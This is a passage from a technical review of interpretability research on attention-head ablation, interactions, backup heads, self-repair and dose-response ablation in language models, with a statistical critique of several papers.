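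This is weaker evidence than it looks. The increase is 1.83 standard deviations above the controls' average, which gives a p-value of about 0.09 when the standard deviation is estimated from five controls, compared with about 0.03 if it were known exactly. With only five controls, a rank-based test can't give a p-value below 1/6. Layer 0 has only 11 other heads, which form 462 possible control sets, so Xu could have run all of them.

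OLMo can also barely do the synthetic task, which is to continue a repeated sequence. It gets 20 of 2,000 prompts right (1%), and only 5 after the ablation. The ablation raises its loss from 9.47 to 11.33, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. The five heads clearly affect the output, but OLMo performs induction too rarely for this result to show much about which heads induction needs.

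On natural text, the difference from the controls is much larger. The models get about 28% of the prompts right before ablation, and ablating the proposed group lowers accuracy to 10.4% for OLMo and 21.1% for Pythia. Xu reports that OLMo's increase in loss is 36 standard deviations above the controls' average, but rightly adds that this is partly because the controls vary so little.

Another problem is that these groups lie entirely in the first few layers. For the synthetic tests, Xu drew the controls from the candidate's own layers. But the general protocol draws them from all the heads outside the candidate, and Xu doesn't mention restricting them to the same layers for the natural-text tests. If those controls came from the whole model, some of the difference may come from the candidate's heads being in early layers.

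Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, because it gave the most consistent results. But adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a fall in one logit alone doesn't show damage. For a single prediction with logits zₖ and correct token t,

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_t$$

In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the log-sum-exp of all the logits must have fallen by 2.95, almost as much as the correct logit. A shift in all the logits explains the small change in loss without later layers rebuilding the missing output, which is Xu's explanation. The ablation still did some damage, since accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points. The logit difference is unaffected by a shift common to all the logits, because the shift cancels out.

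### A group whose removal lowers the loss

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and a router selects a few of them for each token. On natural text, the clusters of heads had almost no relation to the labels. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, was 0.006, compared with 0.35 for Pythia. Xu suspected that heads group differently depending on which experts are active, and so divided the prompts into four sets by routing and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 prompts, the index rose to 0.191.

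To check that this wasn't luck, Xu divided the prompts at random ten times. The best index in each division averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. But the random sets had only about 500 prompts each, while the set that gave 0.191 had 637. The difference matters because each regression estimates 256 numbers. With fewer than two prompts per number, a logistic regression can often fit even random labels perfectly, and its coefficients mean little. Random sets of that larger size would have made a fairer comparison.

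The group of 22 heads found this way failed the closure test. Removing it lowered the loss by 0.65 on the prompts used for clustering and by 1.25 on the others. Xu interprets the heads' output as mostly noise that hurts the model's predictions. This is the paper's most useful result, because the group had passed a statistical check but still didn't behave like a circuit.

The failure is less complete than Xu describes. On the prompts used for clustering, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Xu counts the fall in the logit as being in the wrong direction, but the pass criteria require the logit to fall. Random ablations also lowered the loss here and in both dense models on natural text, so part of this drop may come from the choice of prompts and positions. For example, zeroing heads may make the model less confident when it is wrong.

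### Joint damage and the sum of the members

Even a convincing pass in a comparison against random sets shows only that the group is important, not that its heads form a coalition. The five OLMo heads would pass just as well if ablating each one independently raised the loss by 0.37, or if ablating one head caused the entire increase and ablating the other four had no effect.

Xu doesn't report ablating the heads one at a time, which would take five more ablations and give the sum of their individual effects. Ablating all 32 subsets of the five heads would show every interaction among them and would still take little compute.

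Removing all 16 heads in layer 0 raises the loss by 1.78, slightly less than the 1.85 from removing only the group of five. Xu concludes that the other 11 contribute almost nothing or duplicate what the five do. But in the controls, removing five of those 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average. If removing all 11 does at least that much damage, the interaction between the two sets is at least 1.85 + 0.60 − 1.78 = +0.67, which would make them complements. Another possible explanation is that further removals do little extra damage to a model already doing worse than guessing.

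### Coalition formation as a game

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure et al., 2025) forms groups using hedonic games, a game-theory model in which each player's preferences depend only on who else is in its group. The players are MLP neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned these models to score how well a document matches a search query, using LoRA, which adds a small trainable update to the weights.

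Each pair of neurons gets an affinity φᵢⱼ. One version multiplies the correlation between the two neurons' activations by a factor that is larger when their output directions differ. The other uses ablation or a gradient-based approximation to it. A neuron's utility in a group is the average of its three highest affinities with other members. Games like this, in which only a player's best partners affect its utility, are called top-responsive.

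A division into groups is stable, or in the core, if no set of players would all prefer to leave their present groups and form a new one. Take four players who each value a group only by their best partner in it, with φ(a,b) = 3, φ(c,d) = 2, φ(b,c) = 1 and all other affinities zero. The division {a,d}, {b,c} is unstable because a and b would both do better together. The division {a,b}, {c,d} is stable. This stability applies only to one fixed table of affinities, so the groups may change on other prompts, with another ablation method or after some members are removed.

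To find such a division, the PAC-Top-Cover algorithm samples many small groups. For each player, it finds the sampled group with the highest value for that player and draws arrows from the player to its highest-valued partners in that group. It then looks for a set of players who are all linked by arrows, with no arrows leading outside the set. This set becomes a coalition, and the algorithm removes it and repeats the process with the remaining players. In the example, a and b have arrows to each other, so they can form the first coalition, and c and d then form the second.

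PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough samples, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of groups drawn in the same way would break away. For 14,000 neurons, the paper's formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples per round, up to a constant factor, but Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000. Sampling isn't really necessary, because the table of affinities already shows each neuron's three highest-affinity partners.

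Ablating one of the coalitions did far more damage than ablating a group found by ordinary clustering. On the relevance task, ranking quality fell by 0.14 to 0.17 for the ablation-based coalitions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the models scored about 0.75. It fell by 0.03 to 0.04 for groups from K-means and hierarchical clustering, and by 0.01 to 0.02 for random groups of the same sizes. This is good evidence that the coalitions contain important neurons. Like the closure test, though, this test doesn't compare the joint damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each member alone.

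The evidence for interaction is much weaker. Chowdhury and colleagues report average pair interactions of 0.09 to 0.16 inside the ablation-based coalitions, using a score computed by a linear readout immediately after the layer. But neurons in the same layer run in parallel, so their effects on a linear readout add, much as the direct effects of heads on the logits do. Under this definition, every pair interaction is exactly zero. The reported values must come from something the formula leaves out, such as a normalisation step before the readout.

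The sign is also unclear. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret positive values of both the affinity that forms the coalitions and the score that evaluates them as synergy, but the affinity uses the interaction with a minus sign and the score uses it with a plus sign. If the printed formulas are right, the method groups heads that are substitutes but gives higher scores to groups whose heads are complements.

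Applying the idea to attention heads would require several changes, and nobody appears to have published such a version. The affinities should be based on the model's final logit difference, since heads in one layer also add their outputs and any interaction between them arises later in the model. The game should include heads from different layers. There are few enough heads to measure every pair by ablation, so the gradient approximation is unnecessary. Using the interaction as the affinity would group complements, and a second game with the sign reversed would group substitutes. The method would still assign each head to only one coalition, which poorly suits an S-inhibition head that serves several name movers. Since the affinities cover only pairs, each group would also need a joint ablation. Chowdhury and colleagues also give a rule for matching coalitions from one layer to the next,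 which matters for tracking.

### Communities in the weights

Grouping heads by their weights needs no prompts at all. In a preprint, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, asks how well the directions that one head writes to match the directions that a later head reads from. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI study.) If W is the matrix that an earlier head writes with and R is one that a later head reads with, the coupling is

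$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where the double bars with subscript F stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero when the later head can't read anything that the earlier one writes, and C² averages 1/d for randomly oriented heads, where d is the width of the residual stream. Wang calculates it separately for queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links are unusually strong for their type and the number of layers they span. An algorithm called Louvain then divides the heads into communities with many links inside and few between.

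One of the five communities has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Wang mean-ablated it on prompts in which a block of 128 random tokens appears twice, and measured how much lower the loss was on the second copy than on the first. Ablating the community eliminated 94.7% of this gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for five random sets matched by size and layer. Ablating only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8%.

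Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, each nearly inert alone, carry redundant machinery for induction. The figures don't settle this, because they leave out the damage from removing the 25 while the induction heads stay in place. If that damage is d percentage points, the interaction between the two sets is

$$60.8 + d - 94.7 = d - 33.9$$

If d is close to zero, the 25 heads are substitutes for the induction heads, as Wang suggests. If d is 33.9, the effects of the two sets add, and if it is larger, the sets are complements. One more ablation would decide between these cases. Removing the five induction heads along with 25 random heads from the same layers would also help, because the existing controls don't include the induction heads, and any group that contained them would probably beat those controls.

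Wang ablated similar communities in six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, and reports that the result holds. But Wang ablated only communities with a known function, so nobody knows how often a community found this way would affect any of the model's behavior.

The coupling also measures whether one head could read another's output, not whether the two interact. Heads in the same layer, such as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 or the two complementary Qwen heads, never have a direct link, so they can share a community only through their links to other heads.

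### Information measures

Several recent preprints look for synergy in the statistics of head activity. They mostly build on partial information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe and defend. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y has four parts:

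$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

The redundant part is available from either source alone, each unique part is available from only one source, and the synergistic part is available only from both together. Only I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) and the joint information can be measured directly, so one of the four parts has to be defined separately. A common choice is to define the redundant part as the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Riedl and Rosas warn that this may not suit every kind of data and that no definition is best for all purposes.

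The choice of rule matters a great deal. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent coin flips, and let Y be the pair of results. Each flip provides 1 bit about Y, and together they provide 2. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the flips share no information and Y only records each result separately.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, apply a version of this decomposition to attention heads. They record the length of each head's output vector at every token while a model generates 100 tokens. For each pair of heads, they measure how much of the information about the pair's next values remains synergistic from one token to the next, and how much remains redundant. They average each head's scores over all its pairs and rank the heads from most synergistic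 to most redundant. The most synergistic heads are in the middle layers. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order.

This procedure ranks individual heads, so it doesn't find groups. Riedl and Rosas also point out that the scores cover only pairs. More fundamentally, the method's minimum rule gives a high synergy score to unrelated heads. Suppose two heads vary independently, and each one's current value carries 1 bit about its own next value. Applying the rule at both time steps gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Highly ranked heads may therefore be ones that vary independently of the others. That would also explain the ablation result, because the model would have no similar heads to replace the ablated ones.

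In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same measure to ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Accuracy fell most when they removed the synergistic heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed the redundant heads first. This supports the ranking as a guide to which heads matter, but the same doubt remains about what the ranking measures. They acknowledge that analysing pairs may miss interactions in larger groups.

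In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) calculates Harsanyi dividends from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is, rather than from performance. For each of 500 GSM8K examples, Bouchaffra records which tokens receive each head's largest attention weight. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy H of their records. Bouchaffra's pair dividend is H(a) + H(b) − H(ab), the mutual information between two heads, which can't be negative. Every triple dividend in the study was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among three heads.

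The negative triples are probably an artefact of having too few examples. In the first layer of BERT, nearly all the pair dividends are 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. This is what happens when a head's record is different for every example. Each head alone, each pair and each triple then has the maximum possible entropy, ln 500. The pair dividend is 2 ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.215, and the triple dividend, with Bouchaffra's signs, is

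$$-(3 \ln 500 - 3 \ln 500 + \ln 500) = -6.215$$

Giving every head a unique serial number for each example would produce the same values. The GPT-2 results also fit this explanation. One head in the first layer has a lower entropy, about 5.4 judging by its pair dividends. For a triple that includes this head, the same calculation gives −5.4, and Bouchaffra reports −5.403.

Bouchaffra also used the pair dividends to choose which heads to prune. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. Random removal sometimes did better when 12% of the heads or fewer were pruned.

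### Why dependence differs from joint effect

The interaction between two heads depends partly on what later layers do with their outputs, so even a perfect measure of the dependence between those outputs wouldn't reveal it. Suppose each head outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, ablation sets a head's output to 0, and v is the average amount that the later layers add to the right answer's logit. The later layers might add the average of the two outputs, add 1 if at least one output is 1, or add 1 only if both are.

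| Outputs of the two heads | Mutual information | Interaction if averaged | If one is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1 bit | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| Independent | 0 bits | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |

Two heads can be substitutes, complements or neither, whether their outputs are identical or unrelated. Synergy in the sense of Riedl and Rosas comes closer to measuring this relationship if the target is the model's answer, because it then depends on how later layers combine the heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, instead use the heads' own next values as the target, so their calculations don't include the answer.

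Statistics from the intact model are still useful for making a shortlist, but Gong and colleagues' proof suggests that those based on activations are likely to miss dormant backup heads. Weights might do better, because a head can have the right connections without using them on a given prompt. Nobody seems to have checked whether the eight backup name movers are in the same community as the heads they replace.

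## How the remaining heads respond when others are removed

Removing a head changes what later heads and MLPs read from the residual stream, so later heads may attend to other tokens or pass on different information. An effect measured in the intact model can therefore stop holding as soon as one other head is gone. At that point the experimenter needs the conditional effect, which is the damage from ablating a head after removing a stated set of other heads. For a head u and a single removed head s, it follows from their interaction:

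$$d_{u|s} = d_u - I(u,s)$$

Here $d_u$ is the damage from ablating u in the intact model, and I(u,s) is the interaction between u and s with every other head in place. Ablating u does more damage after s is removed if the two heads are substitutes, and less if they are complements. Ablating an S-inhibition head should do very little damage in a model without name movers or their backups, because it has no heads left to steer.

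When changes in later components make up for part of the damage, researchers call it self-repair.

### Self-repair on IOI, factual recall and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues found the first example in 2022, when they ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and other heads took over much of the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the logit of the model's top answer by more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which had been lowering that logit, now lowered it less.

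Backups appear even in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for them. It is a natural explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues call the first examples of backups largely anecdotal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They compared two quantities. One is the change in a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit. The other is the change in the logit itself when later components are free to respond:

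$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative for a helpful head, which means later components worked worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, which would be expected when later heads depend on the ablated one.

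Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The repair was partial, since ablating these heads still lowered the logit, and it varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablation there. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

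Part of it doesn't involve any head or MLP changing its output. Before the model computes the logits, a normalisation step (LayerNorm) divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left gets scaled up:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

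Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling repairs more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The share should be smaller for a logit difference, because rescaling adds an amount proportional to the quantity being measured. If the head contributed 0.5 to a logit difference of 3, the change would be 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, and rescaling would repair only about a tenth of the loss.

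The result also depends on the type of ablation. One head in Pythia-160M was chosen because it shows the effect clearly. On the tokens where that head mattered most, S′ was smaller than S 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

A second source of compensation is a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and erase less when one of those components is removed. Different neurons do this on different prompts. *GIM* (2025), a method for attributing a model's output to its components, addresses a third source, which is inside the softmax of a single head. A head's attention weights must add up to one. If two tokens carry the same information and the head can no longer attend to the first, the second gets the freed weight, and the head's output may stay the same.

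### Heads that start contributing and heads that stop opposing

On IOI, two kinds of heads compensate for the loss of the three name movers. Gong and colleagues show this by adding up direct contributions to the logit difference before and after zeroing the name movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
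| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The first three rows don't add up to the last because MLPs and other terms also contribute. The backups tripled their contribution, but the 133 heads not labeled as backups made up for slightly more of the loss than the backups did.

The negative name movers probably account for most of that. McDougall and colleagues found in a similar experiment that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, supplied 39% of the total change in direct contributions among later heads. Without the name movers, these heads have much less to suppress, so they stop reducing support for the answer. If the same share applied to the table, the two heads would account for about 0.89 of the 1.16.

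McDougall and colleagues found that negative heads and backup heads respond in opposite ways when the name movers favour a name. Negative heads attend to that name more and lower its logit. Backup heads, which raise the logit of a name they attend to, attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and each reversal raises the correct name's logit.

The interaction formula can't distinguish a backup head from a negative head that weakens after the removal. Suppose a backup contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.9 after the removal, while a negative head contributes −1.0 and then −0.2. Each head's conditional effect, meaning its contribution after the removal, is 0.8 higher than its intact effect, so both heads have an interaction of −0.8 with the removed set and count as substitutes. But only the backup can perform the removed heads' function. Ablating the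 backup after the removal lowers the score by 0.9, whereas ablating the weakened negative head raises it by 0.2. An experimenter therefore has to check the sign of the conditional effect as well as how much it has changed.

What triggers the backups is still unclear, but most of them must rely on something in the name movers' output other than the direction in the residual stream that raises the right name's logit. That direction was the obvious candidate because the name movers write strongly along it. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the name movers' output, removed the part along this direction, and fed the rest into the queries of later heads. Most backups responded about as much as before.

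A backup head's role can also change with further training. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 attended to names as an ordinary name mover does, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Some of this increase was part of a general strengthening, because the model's logit difference roughly tripled over the same training. The negative name movers also grew stronger, although the training rewarded only the right answer.

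### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers found the eight backup heads by hand, using a readout designed for one task. Gong and colleagues propose an automatic search in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (CoAx), a July 2026 preprint, since revised. The experimenter supplies a primary set of heads, S, such as the three name movers, and CoAx ranks every other head by how much its ablation effect grows once S is ablated.

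For each remaining head u, the method compares two changes in the model's logits z:

$$\delta_u = z_{\text{intact}} - z_{\text{without } u}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_{\text{without } S} - z_{\text{without } S \text{ and } u}$$

It measures the size of a change by its "energy",

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_k p_k(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2$$

This is twice the small-change approximation to KL divergence given earlier, with the same symbols, and it covers the whole vocabulary, so the method needs no right answer. The score is

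$$\text{CoAx}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Subtracting the intact effect matters because some heads are important in both states. On IOI, ranking heads by the growth in conditional energy finds the backups much better than ranking them by conditional energy alone.

The two scans take about 2n evaluations for n candidate heads. GPT-2 small needs 283 evaluations, which took 5.7 seconds on one GPU with 48 prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes. Because S is removed all at once, the score combines every interaction between u and the heads in S, whether it involves two heads or more, and these interactions may partly cancel. On IOI, interactions among three or more heads added little, since a version that used only pairs did nearly as well with twice the compute.

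Because CoAx squares each head's effect, it should rank backups near the top and negative heads whose effect weakens near the bottom. The imaginary backup above goes from 0.1 to 0.9, so its squared effect grows by 0.80, while the negative head goes from −1.0 to −0.2, so its squared effect shrinks by 0.96. Gong and colleagues also tested a simpler score, the rise in a head's direct contribution to the logit difference. It recovered the documented backups slightly better than CoAx but repeatedly put negative head 10.7 among its top eight.

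### Why intact-state scores miss a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove their claim about dormant backups with a small artificial model. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where w is the change in the logits that the behaviour needs. With the primaries present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. The two heads thus have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, and no score built from these can rank one above the other. Once the primaries are gone, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating b removes w and ablating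 n still does nothing.

The backup in this proof has an activation of 1 throughout. It is dormant only in that it has no effect when the rest of the model works without it.

Real backups aren't perfectly dormant, so scores from the intact model find some of them. Gong and colleagues measure success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, for which guessing gives 0.5. In the revised abstract, they report 0.941 for CoAx and 0.815 for the best baseline that uses only the intact model. The paper's detailed tables give 0.665 for the best such baseline, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Only eight of the 141 candidates count as correct, so a method with a high ROC-AUC can still rank other heads above some of the backups. The top eight heads in the CoAx ranking include four of the documented backups, and the top 20 include six.

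One score computed from the intact model did almost as well as CoAx. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, and it reached 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only information about one head at a time, but it weakens the practical case that backups are hard to find in the intact model. CoAx had a clearer lead among heads in layers 9 to 11, where all eight backups are, scoring 0.91 against 0.78, so part of the correlation score's success came from picking late heads.

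The ranking depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in average layer, in the damage caused by removing them and in how much their removal changed the output. With each of these as the primary set, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, which is worse than guessing, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

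The test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the name movers and looking for changes. To get around this, Gong and colleagues built a second list without ablating the name movers. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.955 for the correlation score.

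### Whether the recovered heads carry the repair

A head's output could change after a removal without compensating for it. To check, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held other heads at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond. If a head's response helps, freezing that head should lower the logit difference.

| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further loss in logit difference |
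|---|---|
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 0.90 |
| Top eight by correlation with the name movers | 1.97 |
| Top eight by AtP*, a gradient method | 1.36 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

The CoAx heads carry some of the repair. AtP* found none of the documented backups, yet freezing its heads did more damage than freezing the CoAx heads, probably because the test also picks up negative heads. A negative head held at its intact output keeps opposing the answer at full strength, which lowers the logit difference just as silencing a backup would. Freezing can therefore show that a head's response matters, but not whether the head is a backup or a negative head.

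Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the CoAx heads makes the known circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit alone, and defined incompleteness as the gap between the resulting falls in logit difference. According to the revised abstract, adding the recovered heads cut incompleteness from 0.75 to 0.21. The detailed tables give a smaller improvement, from 0.47 to 0.24, and a lower value of 0.18 for heads chosen by conditional energy alone. That last set contained only one of the documented backups on average, so lower incompleteness isn't good evidence that the right heads have been found.

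Another test compared removing the name movers and the CoAx heads with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, hardly better than the 1.24 for random heads. The predicted probabilities matched more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

The evidence is weaker when the tests also cover other kinds of heads. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests with name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads as the primary set. The rank correlation between the CoAx score and how much of the repair each head carried averaged 0.12 and was positive in eleven of the tests, so there seems to be a weak signal. In eight other models, tested on repeated random tokens, adding CoAx heads to circuits worked better than adding random heads in every model, and better than adding the next-strongest induction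 heads in five.

CoAx also depends on the experimenter knowing which heads to remove first, so it is best seen as a way to extend a known group. In the first version of the paper, its ROC-AUC was only 0.60 when it had to find the primary heads itself.

### Ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues describe backups as waking up when the primary heads fail. In an October preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the compensating component was responding to the primary signal all along, and that ablation only reveals this response by removing the signal.

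In their main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four open chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, account for a little over half of the model's ability to tell true from false. The researchers set the core to a chosen level and measured how other components responded.

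If the core's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, the level at dose λ is

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about the verdict. At λ = −1 it has its partner's activation and signals the opposite verdict.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to points on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far past the midpoint as a full swap, and +2 on the false statement, where the "ablation" strengthens the signal. Mean ablation has the same problem on pairs with a small contrast, because a small distance from the midpoint is then a large dose.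 If components respond in proportion to the dose, this would produce some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution E of a later component at each dose. They replaced the component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they found an approximately straight line:

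$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how its contribution depends on the core. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core is neutral and 2 when the core is reversed. Someone who measured only the first two points would think a harmful component had become helpful.

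Most components in this experiment are smaller than attention heads, such as single MLP neurons, single channels of a head's output, and directions found by decomposing weight matrices. Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). This ratio may not hold in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that strongly raise or lower words such as "true" and "wrong".

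They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines fit well, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. They note that this shows the response is smooth between the fitted points but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The responses level off beyond a full reversal.

The slope also tended to be steeper when the weights alone showed a closer match between the core's output direction and the directions that the later component reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in each model. But the match predicted a component's effect in the intact model about equally well, and it doesn't indicate the sign of the slope.

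A single slope is not enough to predict what happens when several components are removed. In models with a two-neuron core, reducing the signal in both neurons at low doses changed later components by more than the sum of the changes from reducing each alone. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that when only one neuron is altered, the other keeps supplying the signal. Three name movers that all favour the same name would do the same, which is a reason to remove a suspected primary set together.

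They also tested the law on IOI in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

### A switch or a straight line

A negative slope means only that a head contributes more when the name movers contribute less. This is true of every head that repairs, whatever the mechanism, so the slopes of the seven IOI heads are not strong evidence against backups that switch on. The table shows four idealised heads. A dose of 1 is the normal signal from the name movers, 0 is no signal, and 2 is twice the normal amount.

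| Head | Dose 2 | Dose 1 | Dose ½ | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that switches on below a dose of ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup on a straight line (own = 1, γ = −1) | −1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Negative head (own = 0, γ = −1) | −2 | −1 | −½ | 0 |
| Relay (own = 0, γ = 1) | 2 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Both backups have no effect in the intact model and a full effect after the removal, so CoAx gives them the same score. The backup whose effect changes linearly is the one in Gong and colleagues' proof. Ablating it causes a drop of (1 − q)w, which shrinks linearly as q rises from 0 to 1. A head can therefore follow the dose law even if it is completely dormant in the intact model, where its own contribution and its response to the name movers cancel out.

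The two papers are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. If E stands for a head's ablation effect and removal takes the dose from 1 to 0, the growth in its squared effect is

$$\text{own}^2 - (\text{own}+\gamma)^2 = |\gamma|\,(2\,\text{own} - |\gamma|)$$

for a counterweight. This is positive when own is more than half the size of the slope. By this simplified calculation, CoAx finds counterweights that can contribute a good deal by themselves and passes over those, like the negative heads, that mostly oppose.

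Where the papers do disagree is over what happens at intermediate doses. Gong and colleagues' own data favour a line. They scaled down the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the average damage from ablating a documented backup at each step:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

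The damage rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no sign of a threshold. It starts at nearly half its final value, so these heads already had an effect in the intact model, and on average that effect was slightly helpful. This is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' more general claim that components which repair already oppose the signal in the intact model, unless "oppose" means only that the slope is negative.

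The straight line is weaker evidence of a gradual response than it looks, because the figures are averages over heads and prompts. If a backup head switched on abruptly at a different point on each prompt, and those points were spread evenly between no removal and full removal, the average would still rise in a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues also fit their lines to averages, over several hundred pairs of statements. Plotting one head's response on one prompt at many levels of removal would show whether it has a threshold.

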